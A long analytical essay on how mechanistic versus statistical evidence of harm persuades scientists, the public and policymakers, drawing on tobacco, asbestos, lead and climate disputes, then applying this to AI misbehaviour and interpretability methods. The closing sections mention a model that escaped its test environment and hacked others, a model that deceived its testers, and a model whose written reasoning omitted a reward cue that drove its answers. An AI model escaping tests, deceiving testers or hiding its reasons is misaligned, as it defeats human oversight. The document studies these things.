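| Leaded petrol | EPA orders the first cuts on health grounds, 1973 | Weak for low exposure | Petrol lead traced into air and snow; harm clear only at high doses |
| | Specialists agree that low exposure harms children, mid-1980s to early 1990s | Fairly strong | Petrol lead traced into blood; effects on the brain partly known |
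| | Fuel companies: no clear date of admission | – | – |
| Asbestos | Britain controls dust, 1931 | Strong for scarring | Good for scarring |
| | Specialists agree that it causes cancer, 1955–65 | Very strong | Very little |
| | EPA bans most products, 1989; a court strikes down most of the ban, 1991 | Very strong | Partial: long, thin, durable fibres do most harm |
| | Producers concede only in part, and still defend white asbestos | Very strong | Fairly detailed |
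| Climate change | Specialists agree on a human influence, 1995; industry advisers accept the greenhouse effect in private | Fairly weak | Strong, except on the amount of warming |
| | EPA finds that greenhouse gases endanger the public, 2009; it withdraws the finding, 2026 | Strong, then stronger | Strong |

Specialists did not wait for a complete mechanism in any of the four disputes. They accepted that asbestos causes cancer when they could barely explain how, because the statistics made any other cause very unlikely. Climate scientists could accept weaker statistics because they already understood the physics. Strong evidence of one kind seems to make up for weak evidence of the other, as we would expect from Bayes' rule, though four disputes are too few to prove it.

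Governments' decisions follow the evidence much less closely. The EPA first restricted lead when the evidence about low exposure was limited, and it withdrew its 2009 climate finding after both the mechanistic and the statistical evidence had grown stronger.

Only the tobacco companies made a clear public concession soon after scientists described a mechanism in detail, and they were also facing lawsuits and embarrassing documents.

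### Why a demand for mechanism suits a company

Manufactured doubt is a campaign by an interested party to make a settled finding look unsettled. In *Doubt is Their Product* (2008), Michaels quotes a cigarette executive's remark that "doubt is our product". The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway call the method the "Tobacco Strategy" in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010). They write that it was also used against the evidence on asbestos, acid rain, the ozone hole and global warming (quoted in LitCharts, *Secondhand Smoke Quotes in Merchants of Doubt*).

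The campaign relies on real scientists. *Science for Sale* (Michaels 2020) describes a "product defense industry" of consultants who publish studies in journals where like-minded experts review them, and who run another study if the results are unfavorable. According to Proctor, even before the American companies' campaign of 1954, German tobacco manufacturers had founded their own journal and scientific academy to defend smoking against health campaigners.

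A company can benefit from demanding a mechanism without winning the scientific argument, because it can keep selling while the argument lasts. The demand can prolong the argument because every answer raises another question. When doctors find that smokers get more lung cancer, the company can ask what in the smoke is responsible. When chemists find benzo[a]pyrene, it can ask what the chemical does inside a cell, and when biologists find damage to the p53 gene, it can ask how that damage leads to a tumour.

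These are good questions that scientists would want to answer anyway. Proctor notes that once the sceptics were persuaded in the 1950s, medical attention moved from whether smoking causes cancer to how. The industry could then present research into how smoking causes cancer as if people were still arguing about whether it does. According to the LitCharts study guide to *Merchants of Doubt*, the industry's research committee funded work on unanswered questions, such as why some smokers never get cancer.

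A company could make a detailed mechanism look weak by multiplying the probabilities that each step is right. If a mechanism has ten steps and scientists are 95% sure of each, independently of the others, the chance that all ten are right is 0.95^10, or about 60%. If they divide the same process into 20 steps and are 95% sure of each, the chance falls to about 36%. The company could then say that scientists become less certain as they learn more.

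The mistake is to ignore the direct evidence that the first step leads to the last. Williamson argues that strong enough statistics show that some complete chain exists, even if scientists have one of the links wrong. Cornfield's inequality limits how long a sceptic can keep proposing confounders for a large risk, but there is no comparable limit on how many steps in the mechanism a sceptic can ask about.

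In lawsuits over passive smoking, tobacco companies' experts set an impossible standard for establishing the mechanism of disease. Even after the companies had admitted that smoking causes lung cancer, they argued that it had not caused the plaintiffs' cancers.

But an industry can manufacture doubt even when the mechanism is known, by demanding whichever kind of evidence is missing and promoting whichever kind helps it. The mechanism of climate change was well understood, so opponents of regulation argued about the temperature record, the amount of warming and the cost. The lead industry defended itself with its own account of how the body gets rid of lead, and chrysotile producers cite laboratory work on how fast their fibres dissolve.

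### When the demand is fair

Some people are right to ask for a mechanism. *Manufacturing Consent*, a post on the Schachtman Law blog, argues that accusations of "manufacturing doubt" ignore the value of dissent. It cites the sociologist Robert Merton, who counted "organized skepticism" among the basic norms of science. Company funding doesn't make an argument wrong, but it does give readers good reason to check the argument more carefully.

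The demand for a mechanism is most reasonable when the correlation is weak or another cause could easily explain it. Mobile phones are a good example. Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms* reviewed the research up to about 2013. Most of the published studies from a large international project found no link between phones and brain cancer, but a few small studies of long-term users found a slightly higher risk of some tumours. Radio waves caused measurable changes in cells, but nobody knew whether these were harmful. Chance or faulty memory could produce a correlation that small, so it was fair to ask for evidence that the changes in cells could lead to cancer.

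One way to judge whether a demand for evidence is sincere is to ask whoever makes it which finding would be enough, then see how they respond when somebody produces it. DuPont eventually kept its promise about CFCs, but Imperial Tobacco still professed doubt seven years after the p53 finding.

Honest and manufactured doubt can also exist about the same question. When an American government panel considered listing talc contaminated with asbestos-like fibres as a cause of cancer, companies hired consultants to attack the studies. An article published by the National Education Policy Center quotes an internal document: "Time to come up with more confusion!" But some of the uncertainty was real. When IARC assessed talc in 2024, it still considered the human evidence on ovarian cancer limited.

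### Other explanations for when people acted

In 1956 Charles Cameron, the medical director of the American Cancer Society, said that if the same evidence had been brought against spinach, nobody would have objected to banning it. Proctor quotes this to show how strong the case against smoking was, but it also suggests that how much people would lose by giving something up affects how much proof they demand.

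Cheap substitutes could explain the timing of several decisions. Carmakers needed unleaded petrol for their catalytic converters, and DuPont was developing replacements for CFCs. In both cases a powerful company had something to gain from a change, or at least less to lose. Tobacco companies had no harmless cigarette to sell instead, and replacing fossil fuels means rebuilding much of the economy.

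However, regulation may also be part of the reason substitutes exist, because it encourages companies to look for them. Hansen and Tickner argue that cheap saccharin had discouraged the development of other low-calorie sweeteners, and that the mistaken action against it helped to change this. If companies develop a substitute because they expect a regulation, the substitute can look like the reason for the regulation.

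The cost of regulation is a closely related explanation. The EPA's 1985 lead rule looked like good value, whereas parts of the agency's asbestos ban looked very expensive for each life saved. The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* blames delay both on industries that fear short-term costs and on scientists who wait for very strong evidence before accepting a causal link. Cost doesn't explain everything, since the EPA's repeal of vehicle emission standards would, by the agency's main estimate, cost more than it saved.

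Litigation explains the tobacco companies' behaviour better than it explains any government's. American states were suing the companies, and so were smokers in Florida, as a group. Risi and Proctor (2020) report that the smokers' case went to trial in Miami in 1998 and that the jury awarded $145 billion in 2000, although the Florida Supreme Court later broke up the group and threw out the award. Philip Morris acknowledged the medical consensus after the trial began but before the jury made the award.

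The effect of the tobacco companies' internal documents is hard to separate from that of litigation. Some leaked to the press first and encouraged people to sue, while others became public only because lawyers could demand them in lawsuits. The documents changed the question from whether cigarettes were dangerous to whether the companies had lied, which a jury can decide without understanding the biology.

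Visible victims can bring fast action. Cities banned leaded petrol soon after the refinery deaths of 1924, but the American government took decades to respond to the less visible harm to children. Visible victims also make a danger seem urgent, even though it may be smaller than people fear. In 1976 the government planned to vaccinate the whole country because 12 soldiers had fallen ill and one had died, but the epidemic it feared never came.

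### Four cases in which the alarm was right

All four disputes are famous because the danger was real. Like Wagner's initial list of mesothelioma patients, they lack a comparison group. If companies always demand a mechanism, historians who study only real dangers will find that the demand always caused harmful delay, and they will miss the false alarms in which it would have prevented a mistake.

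The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) tried to fill this gap. An earlier volume had described only dangers that governments ignored for too long, and when its editors asked industry for examples of needless precaution, they received none that they thought suitable. For the second volume, Hansen and Tickner collected 88 cases that critics had called overregulation or false alarms. They counted a case as a false positive only if a government had taken action against a suspected risk and later evidence showed with "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the risk did not exist. Their list divides as follows:

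| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence is still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| Nobody regulated it | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | 4 | Swine flu |

The critics' examples of false alarms had included global warming, ozone depletion and lung cancer from passive smoking. Hansen and Tickner concluded that false positives are rare and that fear of them is misplaced.

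The four false positives arose in different ways. Saccharin was suspected of being harmful because it caused tumours in rats. In 1968 American regulators withdrew permission to irradiate canned bacon because animals fed irradiated food had fewer surviving young, but later reviews found irradiated food safe to eat. In 1971 the government had farmers plant extra maize because it expected a crop disease to return and destroy much of the harvest. The disease came back but did far less damage, probably because the weather had changed.

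Of the four cases, swine flu did the most harm to people. Officials feared an epidemic because the outbreak among the soldiers fitted several theories about when dangerous strains return. British researchers gave the virus to six volunteers, four of whom had only minor symptoms, but the programme went ahead and vaccinated about 40 million people. By mid-December doctors had reported 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, including six deaths. Guillain-Barré was more than five times as common among vaccinated people, and officials suspended the programme because of that correlation, although scientists understood little about the disease.

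According to Hansen and Tickner, two of these false alarms began with animal experiments, two with forecasts, and none with a strong correlation between an exposure and a disease in people. Research into the mechanism corrected only the mistake about saccharin, and that took about twenty years.

In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) raised serious objections to an earlier version of the review, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). Cox welcomed the attempt to count false alarms but argued that the reviewers had called risks "real" on weak grounds. For example, they had treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as measurements and uncertain correlations as known causes. Such rules could classify a nonexistent risk as real, which might explain why the reviewers found so few false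 positives.

The Scientific Alliance, a British group critical of environmental regulation, objects in *The perils of precaution* that Hansen and Tickner's definition leaves out scares that did harm without any regulation. Its example is the MMR vaccine, which some parents refused for their children after a study of 12 children suggested a link with autism. The group is wrong to say that Hansen and Tickner considered the link unsettled, but it is right that their definition excludes such harm. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might classify some of the cases differently.

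The 32 unsettled cases make the larger difference. Of the other 32, which Hansen and Tickner classed as either real or false, 4 were false, or one in eight. If half of the unsettled risks also proved harmless, the figure would be 20 of 64, or nearly one in three. It is much harder to show that something is safe than that it is dangerous, so many false alarms could remain unsettled indefinitely.

The 88 cases were also not a random sample of warnings, since most came from a few books and articles by people who thought regulation had gone too far. In *Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants*, Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues (2013) show how much the choice of cases can matter in a different debate. A book based on several prominent cases had argued that Europe replaced the United States as the more cautious regulator around 1990. Wiener and colleagues examined a representative sample of 100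 risks and found such a reversal in only 5%.

Hansen and Tickner did not sort their cases by whether anyone knew a mechanism when the warning was first raised, so their counts can't show whether a known mechanism makes a warning more likely to be right. To find out, researchers would need to do the equivalent of a cohort study, listing warnings as people first raise them, recording the statistical and mechanistic evidence available at the time, and waiting to see which dangers are real.

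## Are people and policymakers more persuaded by mechanisms or by statistics?

In experiments, people usually give more weight to an explanation of how something happens than to statistics that support the same conclusion. This preference can mislead them, because even irrelevant detail about a mechanism makes an explanation look better. Experiments with officials have mostly used statistics, and nobody seems to have shown officials both kinds of evidence about the same danger.

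### What people ask about a car crash

Ahn, Kalish and colleagues (1995), in *The Role of Covariation Versus Mechanism Information in Causal Attribution*, asked people what they would want to know to explain events such as John's accident on Route 7 yesterday. They could have asked for statistics, such as whether other drivers also crashed that night, but most asked questions that would test a possible mechanism, such as whether John was drunk or the car had a mechanical fault.

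This doesn't prove that mechanisms carry extra weight, because a mechanism may persuade only by implying a correlation. Anyone who learns that John can't drive can infer that he crashes more often than other people. *Causal Mechanisms* (Johnson and Ahn, 2017) describes how the fourth experiment controlled for this. One group read statements like "John does not know how to drive" and rated how strong a correlation each implied. A second group read either the same statement or a purely statistical one of equal strength, such as that John is much more likely than others to have an accident. People blamed the suspected cause more when they had read the mechanism.

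The experiment was about why one accident happened, which is closer to a court's question than to an epidemiologist's. Later experiments with 1,730 participants suggest that the question affects how people weigh evidence. Participants relied more on mechanism and less on correlation when judging how good an explanation was than when judging how strong a cause was, though both kinds of information affected both judgements.

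Mechanisms also affect whether people believe statistics. In a 2002 trial, duct tape removed 85% of warts and freezing removed 60%. Johnson and Ahn expect many people to doubt this result until they hear the researchers' explanation that the tape irritates the skin, which provokes the immune system to attack the virus. Later trials found little or no benefit from duct tape, so people who doubted the first result were probably right, and hearing the explanation would have changed their minds.

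A known mechanism can also make a long delay believable. People normally find it easier to connect two events that happen close together. But in experiments with a ball rolling down a hidden ramp, they were more willing to see a causal link after a long delay if they thought the ramp was shallow. Cancers often appear decades after exposure to smoke or asbestos, so knowing of a slow mechanism might make these links easier to accept.

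### AIDS, casinos and spring break

Morgan Slusher and Craig Anderson compared the two kinds of argument in 1996. They gave people written arguments that casual contact does not spread AIDS. Some explained how the disease does spread, and others gave figures showing no correlation between casual contact and AIDS. Tobin and Weary (2008) report in *The Effects of Causal Uncertainty, Causal Importance, and Initial Attitude* that people who read the explanation, with or without the figures, changed their beliefs more than people who read only the figures.

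Tobin and Raymundo (2009) report in *Persuasion by Causal Arguments* that people who initially disagreed with a claim discounted statistics but not a causal explanation. If this result holds generally, it is the best experimental evidence that a mechanism could persuade people whom statistics do not.

But this experiment used statistics to show that something was safe, which is harder than using them to show that harm happens. Someone who reads that nobody has caught AIDS from a handshake can still worry about being the first, whereas an explanation of how the virus spreads addresses that worry. Explanations may therefore have a smaller advantage over statistics in warnings.

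Tobin and Weary wrote similar arguments against legalising casinos in Ohio. To support the claim that casinos attract poorer people, they explained in one version that gambling offers them a chance to escape financial hardship, and said in another that low-income people make up about 78% of the crowd at slot machines. They also varied how serious the claims were, blaming casinos for crime and drug addiction in the strong arguments and for speeding and parking violations in the weak ones.

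Among people who disagreed with the message, strong causal arguments persuaded more than weak ones only if they doubted their own understanding of causes and thought such understanding important. Tobin and Weary infer that the others did not read the causal arguments carefully.

Tobin and Raymundo tried to make readers more careful by telling some of them that an expert was good at pinpointing causes. They analysed responses from 97 students who read the expert's case against a longer spring break. The expert's strong arguments were that a longer break would lead to stress and lower grades, while the weak arguments were about having less time for email. The strong arguments were more persuasive among students who had read that the expert was good at pinpointing causes. The effect was small, and the combination of expertise and argument strength accounted for about 4.5% of the variation in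 attitudes that the rest of the design left unexplained.

In these experiments, "strong" and "weak" described how unpleasant the consequences were. Tobin and Weary then varied the quality of the explanations in a second experiment. Readers who valued understanding causes but doubted their own understanding had more confidence in the better explanations and were more persuaded by them. Other readers were not more persuaded by the better explanations, so many people may fail to notice when an account of a mechanism is poor.

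People can also go on believing an explanation after its evidence has been discredited. Tobin and Raymundo cite experimental work from 1980 in which people did this after explaining to themselves why two things were related. This tendency would keep people believing a warning after the study behind it proved flawed, whether the warning was true or false.

### A 400-word text on global warming

Climate change offers a test on a subject where many people already have strong political views. Ranney and Clark, in *Climate Change Conceptual Change* (2016), describe seven experiments. In the first, they surveyed 270 people in San Diego parks and community college classes, and asked them to explain how global warming works:

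| What people mentioned | Share |
|---|---|
| Gases in the atmosphere trapping heat | 12% |
| The greenhouse effect by name | 3% |
| Any attempt to distinguish types of energy or light | 1% |
| A correct account of light absorption | 0% |

Most people accepted that the world was warming (80%) and that humans were significantly responsible (77%), but 74% wrongly thought that damage to the ozone layer was a major cause. So most had accepted the scientific conclusion without knowing the mechanism, perhaps because they trusted scientists or had seen reports of rising temperatures.

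Survey respondents who understood the mechanism better were somewhat more likely to accept global warming. The correlation was 0.22, so differences in understanding accounted for about 5% of the variation in acceptance. Other researchers found similar correlations in Germany. But people who already accept climate change may read more about it, so these surveys can't show that understanding changed anyone's mind.

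In the next four experiments, Ranney and Clark taught people the mechanism of global warming. The lessons lasted between two and 45 minutes, and one used a 400-word text. People learned the mechanism, remembered much of it when tested later, and became more willing to accept global warming. This happened among conservatives as well as liberals.

Ranney and Clark think mechanisms are special because they force opponents to be specific. Someone who denies the danger has to find a mistake in the mechanism, propose a different mechanism, or show that the effect is too small to matter. This is a good argument, but opponents who accept the mechanism can still find plenty to dispute about the size of its effect, as the Energy Department's 2025 report did.

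Their sixth experiment suggests that mechanisms aren't the only thing that persuades people. They gave people seven relevant statistics with no account of the mechanism, and acceptance rose again. In the seventh experiment, they used true but misleading statistics. Acceptance fell, and people became much less confident in their own knowledge.

None of the seven experiments tested a misleading mechanism, so they can't show that mechanisms are harder to abuse than statistics. Ångström's argument that carbon dioxide's absorption of infrared was already saturated relied on such a mechanism, and it misled scientists for half a century. The public would presumably find an argument like that at least as hard to see through.

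### Equal probabilities, different verdicts

People sometimes discount a statistic even after they accept what it implies. In 1992 the psychologist Gary Wells asked mock jurors about a bus accident in which nobody was sure whose bus was to blame. If the Blue Bus Company runs 80% of the buses on the road, the chance that it was responsible is about 80%. The chance is also 80% if two companies run equally many buses and a witness who is right 80% of the time identifies a blue one.

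*Jurors' Use of Naked Statistical Evidence* (Niedermeier, Kerr and Messé, 1999) summarises Wells's finding as a difference between telling jurors there is an 80% chance that the defendant did it and giving them evidence, 80% reliable, that the defendant did it. Jurors gave about the same probability of guilt in both cases, but were much less willing to find against the defendant on the statistic alone. Other experimenters have since obtained the same result using the same bus company scenario.

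The witness in this example doesn't supply a mechanism, since the colour of the bus doesn't explain how the accident happened. The testimony is more persuasive than the statistic because it depends on what happened. If another company's bus had been there, the witness would probably have named a different colour, but the Blue Bus Company would still have run 80% of the buses.

The jurors' reluctance can also be justified. If courts always blamed the company with the most buses, the Blue Bus Company would pay for every unidentified accident although it caused only 80% of them, and its competitors would have no reason to drive carefully. A legislator writing a rule for all bus companies doesn't face this problem. Wells's result therefore helps explain why a judge like Nimmo Smith hesitated over one man's cancer, but it gives much less reason to expect legislators to ignore rates of harm.

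### Irrelevant neuroscience

An explanation can look better simply because it mentions something happening inside the brain. In 2008 Deena Weisberg and colleagues gave people good and bad explanations of psychological phenomena, some with added neuroscience that experts had confirmed was irrelevant to the logic. As The New Atlantis reports, people without expert training preferred the explanations with added neuroscience, while experts did not. The added neuroscience was especially effective at hiding the faults in bad explanations.

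Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues (2015), in *Superfluous Neuroscience Information Makes Explanations of Psychological Phenomena More Appealing*, found the same effect in experiments with 385 students. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015), in *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, found that pictures of the brain added nothing to the text's appeal. They also found that technical language mattered little, since "brain scans" impressed people as much as "fMRI imaging".

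The preference extends beyond neuroscience. *Does expertise moderate the seductive allure of reductive explanations?* (2019) summarises a 2016 study by Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor in which people overrated explanations of biology that contained irrelevant chemistry. They seem to assume that explanations in terms of smaller parts are better. This may be one reason a company's demand for the next, more detailed step in a mechanism can sound reasonable to the public, even when that step has no bearing on whether the product is dangerous.

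Brain images once seemed to have a similar effect. McCabe and Castel (2008) ran three experiments with fictional news articles about brain research, some with a brain image and others with a bar graph or no picture. Readers rated the reasoning as better when the article had a brain image. *The Seductive Allure of "Seductive Allure"* (Farah and Hook, 2013) objects that a brain image can carry real information about the result, which would give readers good reason to find it persuasive.

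*On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image* (Michael, Newman and colleagues, 2013) repeated the study in ten experiments with nearly 2,000 people. It combined its results with the original ones and found that a brain image made little or no difference. The upper end of the estimated range was only 0.14 points on the rating scale (Calin-Jageman, *dat.michael2013*). Other researchers found that images helped only when readers had first seen an article without one, so the effect may depend on readers comparing the two.

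Adding irrelevant neuroscience to an explanation influences people more reliably than adding brain images, but it mainly affects how satisfying they find the explanation, and often doesn't change whether they agree with a scientific finding. People may therefore find a detailed account of a mechanism satisfying without becoming more willing to believe the conclusion or support a new law.

### What Brazilian mayors did with research

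Most of the experiments on mechanisms used students or members of the public. The best experiments on officials tested whether they use research at all, rather than whether mechanisms or statistics persuade them more.

Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, worked with 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. In one experiment, mayors and other municipal officials were willing to pay to learn the results of studies of a policy's effects, and they changed their beliefs after seeing them. They valued larger studies more, which suggests they understood at least the basics of statistical evidence.

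On average, however, the mayors did not distinguish between studies from rich and poor countries. A policy that works in a rich country will work in a Brazilian town only if the steps that make it work also happen there. The mayors' choices don't suggest that they thought much about how the policies worked, though they may have had good reasons to think the results would carry over.

In the second experiment, Hjort and colleagues invited mayors to a session about sending reminder letters to taxpayers. They found that telling mayors about the research raised the probability that their municipality would adopt the letters by 10 percentage points. Columbia Business School describes this as a 33% increase, measured 15 to 24 months later among officials who attended. The two figures imply a rise from about 30% to 40%.

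This is a large effect for one meeting and a printed summary, and the outcome was a policy rather than an answer on a questionnaire. But reminder letters are cheap and bring in tax revenue, and no powerful industry opposes them. The mechanism is also obvious, since people sometimes forget to pay. The result shows that officials will act on good statistics when they have little to lose, which fits the history of catalytic converters and CFC substitutes better than that of tobacco.

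American legislators may be open to information too. Adam Zelizer briefed about 75 legislators in a southern state on real bills. He chose four of 16 bills at random for each legislator, to separate the effect of a briefing from the legislator's existing interests. The Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise* presents the experiment as a reason for optimism about how lawmakers respond to information.

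### Confidence intervals

Officials may use statistics without taking enough account of how uncertain they are. A confidence interval is the usual way to report this uncertainty, and a narrower interval means a more precise estimate. Suppose an official expects a school programme to raise attendance by 2 percentage points, and would be surprised by anything below −2 or above 6. Two studies each estimate a rise of 6 points, but one is much more precise:

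| | Study's estimate and 95% confidence interval | What the official should now expect |
|---|---|---|
| Precise study | 6 points (4 to 8) | 5.2 points |
| Imprecise study | 6 points (−2 to 14) | 2.8 points |

The last column comes from Bayes' rule, assuming that both the official's beliefs and the study's errors follow a bell curve. The precise study has an interval half as wide as the official's range, so it should get four times as much weight as the official's first guess. The imprecise study has an interval twice as wide as the official's range, so it should get a quarter as much weight as the first guess.

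In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) worked with the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank to test how policymakers, people who run development programmes, and researchers respond to evidence about a programme's results. Participants paid relatively little attention to confidence intervals, and they changed their beliefs more when a programme had done better than they expected than when it had done worse.

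Before seeing any results, the policymakers expected more from the programmes than the other two groups did. They were also more certain of their expectations, although they said they knew less about the programmes.

The mayors' preference for larger studies may be consistent with this. Anyone can compare two sample sizes, but interpreting a confidence interval takes some training. If this explains their preference, the way researchers present statistics could affect officials as much as the statistics themselves. A relative risk of 1.2 with a wide interval might alarm an official nearly as much as the same figure with a narrow one.

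The preference for good news could make warnings less effective, because evidence that a technology is harmful is bad news for an official who has promoted it. But Vivalt and Coville studied aid programmes, not dangerous products, and an official who already dislikes an industry might welcome evidence against it.

### Danish politicians and unwelcome evidence

Motivated reasoning means interpreting evidence to suit what one already wants to believe. In *The Role of Evidence in Politics* (2017), Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues studied it in politicians, using an old argument over whether private companies should provide public services. They expected politicians to reject evidence that contradicted their attitudes, but thought politicians might eventually accept it if there was enough.

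As predicted, the 954 Danish local politicians in the experiments resisted unwelcome evidence. Contrary to the second prediction, Quartz's *Researchers have shown that politicians don’t let facts get in the way* reports that they resisted more when they received more of it. Christensen called this a surprise and "kind of depressing". Ordinary voters responded in largely the same way, according to Aarhus University's *Attitudes trump facts in Danish politics*.

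Christensen and Moynihan (2020), in *Motivated reasoning and policy information*, asked Danish politicians and members of the public to interpret information about schools and care for the elderly, and had some of them justify their answers. They concluded that politicians were more resistant than the public to attempts to reduce motivated reasoning. Politicians defend their positions for a living, so asking them for reasons may just prompt them to do it again.

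These experiments measured immediate reactions, but the public disputes lasted for decades. In *Politicians reject evidence that conflicts with their beliefs*, Dahlmann and Petersen, two of the original researchers, expect evidence to affect political attitudes eventually, because few politicians can stay credible if they deny unambiguous evidence for years. This may be truer in Denmark than elsewhere, as they partly acknowledge.

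The Danish results only partly conflict with Slusher and Anderson's. In both cases people resisted statistics that contradicted their beliefs, but Slusher and Anderson's readers did not resist an explanation of the mechanism, and the Danish researchers did not offer one. An explanation might have worked better on the politicians, but their beliefs about private companies are part of their identity in a way that most people's beliefs about whether handshakes spread AIDS are not.

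### Which research each party cites

Citations show how politicians use research outside experiments. Alexander Furnas and colleagues studied the use of science in American policy documents over about 25 years. Ruiz-Branch reports in *Policy decisions affected by party affiliation, views about science* that Democrats cited science nearly twice as often as Republicans in congressional committees, and that the difference was fivefold in think tanks.

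The parties also cite different research. Furnas and Wang (2026), in *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential*, looked for papers that both parties had cited. Kellogg Insight's *Divided in politics, united in science* reports that only 6.7% of nearly 200,000 papers qualified.

This figure somewhat exaggerates the division. The documents contained about 425,000 citations, or roughly two for each paper, so many papers must have been cited only once and couldn't have been cited by both parties, whatever their subject. Still, the overlap varies by topic. Northwestern University's *Northwestern study finds bipartisan-cited science is rarely used by policymakers* reports Furnas as saying that Democrats and Republicans cite some of the same economists on tax, but overlap little on race, gender or global climate resilience.

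A citation also doesn't show that the research persuaded anyone. Committee staff may decide on a policy first and then look for supporting papers. Neither analysis sorts papers by whether they contain statistical or mechanistic evidence. Climate science has plenty of both, so its low overlap suggests that a well-understood mechanism isn't enough to bring the parties together.

### Experiments on AI risk

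The closest study of legislators and AI took place in late 2021, before chatbots made the subject prominent. Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, emailed more than 7,300 American state legislative offices about AI policy. Some emails told a story and others gave expert information, while a control group received only background on the organisation sending the emails. They found that expert information increased engagement by 28% and stories increased it by 34%.

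Engagement measures attention, so an office could respond to an email and still reject its argument. The two types of email also don't correspond to mechanism and statistics. A story about one person harmed by an AI system may leave out how the system went wrong, and expert information could include either kind of evidence.

Recent experiments with the public have mostly varied the subject of a message or how personal it is. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them. Existential risk, the danger of human extinction or something comparably bad, did worst in every demographic group.

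*The As-If Machine* (2026) tested an AI tool that helps people write a story about how a policy risk might affect their own lives. In two experiments, the tool made distant risks feel closer than a single ready-made story did. The paper acknowledges that such a tool could also make a manufactured risk feel closer. Feeling close to a danger is not evidence that it exists, and anyone trying to persuade legislators also faces the temptation to choose what persuades over what is true.

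Two other projects from 2026 are less informative because they had no control group. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard talk and discussion. The median estimate of the risk from AI developed without restraint rose from 50% to 70%, and people who knew less about the subject changed their minds more. But the respondents had chosen to attend, they heard many arguments at once, and some may have given the answer they thought the organisers wanted.

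Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups that reacted to messages about AI in July and August. The firm recommends starting with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, then describing an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and hacked others, and then discussing catastrophe. It reports that this sequence appealed to both conservatives and liberals. The escape example shows how the model behaved, but the firm did not compare it with an explanation of what happened inside the model.

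One experiment compared experience of AI with information about it. Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv randomly assigned more than 1,500 workers to a human or an AI manager, and weeks later asked their views on using AI in public policy. King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026) reports that working for an AI manager hardly affected those views, while factual information changed them significantly. The AI manager did nothing alarming, though, so a dramatic failure could have had a stronger effect.

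Existing attitudes are likely to interfere here too. In two experiments with German citizens, *Motivated reasoning about artificial intelligence in public policy* found that people's feelings about AI strongly biased how they interpreted evidence about it in all three policy areas tested.

As of early December 2026, no published experiment appears to have tested whether internal evidence about an AI system persuades legislators or the public more than a behavioural demonstration does. Such an experiment would not be hard to run. Researchers could take a system that had deceived its testers and randomly assign legislative offices to receive a record of what it did, a finding about its activations, or both. Specialists would first need to confirm that the two pieces of evidence were equally strong, much as Ahn and colleagues matched their statements about John. Another group of offices could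 receive the behavioural record with irrelevant technical detail about the model, to test whether legislators were responding to the internal evidence or just to the impression that somebody had looked inside.

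## What do outside and inside evidence show about AI misbehaviour?

The clearest evidence that AI models misbehave comes from what they do, and the best evidence of why usually comes from changing something and running the model again. Internal evidence has shown that models represent information they don't write down, and that altering their activations can make them more or less likely to do harm. But when Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used both kinds of evidence to investigate real incidents in 2026, the internal results were the least conclusive.

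Internal evidence isn't always mechanistic. A pattern in a model's activations may only be correlated with bad behaviour, much as the abnormal cells Auerbach found were correlated with smoking. Researchers can also experiment on a model without looking inside it. They can rerun it from the same point hundreds of times and change one thing, which nobody could do with a smoker.

These are the main methods, from the outside in:

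| Method | What researchers start with | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| Watching actions | A test, or a record of real use | What the model did, and how often |
| Reading the chain of thought | The reasoning the model wrote before acting | The reasons it gave |
| Follow-up questions | A record paused partway, with a question added | The model's answer |
| Resampling | A record cut off at a chosen point, often with edited evidence | How often the model acts the same way again |
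| Probe | Activations from labelled examples | A score for new activations |
| Steering | A pattern of activations linked to a concept | Any change in behaviour when they alter the pattern |
| Natural language autoencoder | One activation | A paragraph describing it |
| J-lens | One activation | A ranked list of words |

### Watching, reading and asking

A record of what a model did is hard to dispute because it doesn't depend on anyone's theory of why the model did it. But behaviour in a test may not carry over to ordinary use. A model may behave well because it recognises the test, or badly because the testers set out to provoke it.

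The chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts, and it can omit what most influenced the model. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, and it always gave one. When they added a line to its instructions implying a reward for even numbers, it nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Someone who read only the model's words would have missed the reason, but comparing its answers with and without the extra line was enough to find it.

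Researchers can also interrupt a model and ask what it is doing. The answers sometimes contain things the model had not written down, but they depend on the question's wording. Anthropic found that a vague question such as "What's going on?" often got a different response than a direct question about whether the model was connected to the real internet.

Resampling means re-running a model from a chosen point in a record, often after editing the evidence it is given. This gives intervention evidence without requiring the model to report its reasons honestly. However, an edited record may look artificial, and if the model did something harmful earlier in the record, it may simply carry on. Another AI model usually grades the results, because there are too many for people to read.

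### Reading and changing activations

Activations are long lists of numbers, as Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains. The simplest way to read them is with a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on labelled examples, such as honest and dishonest answers. Probes take little compute, but each one detects only what researchers chose to look for. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) also warns that a probe may find information that the model encodes but doesn't use.

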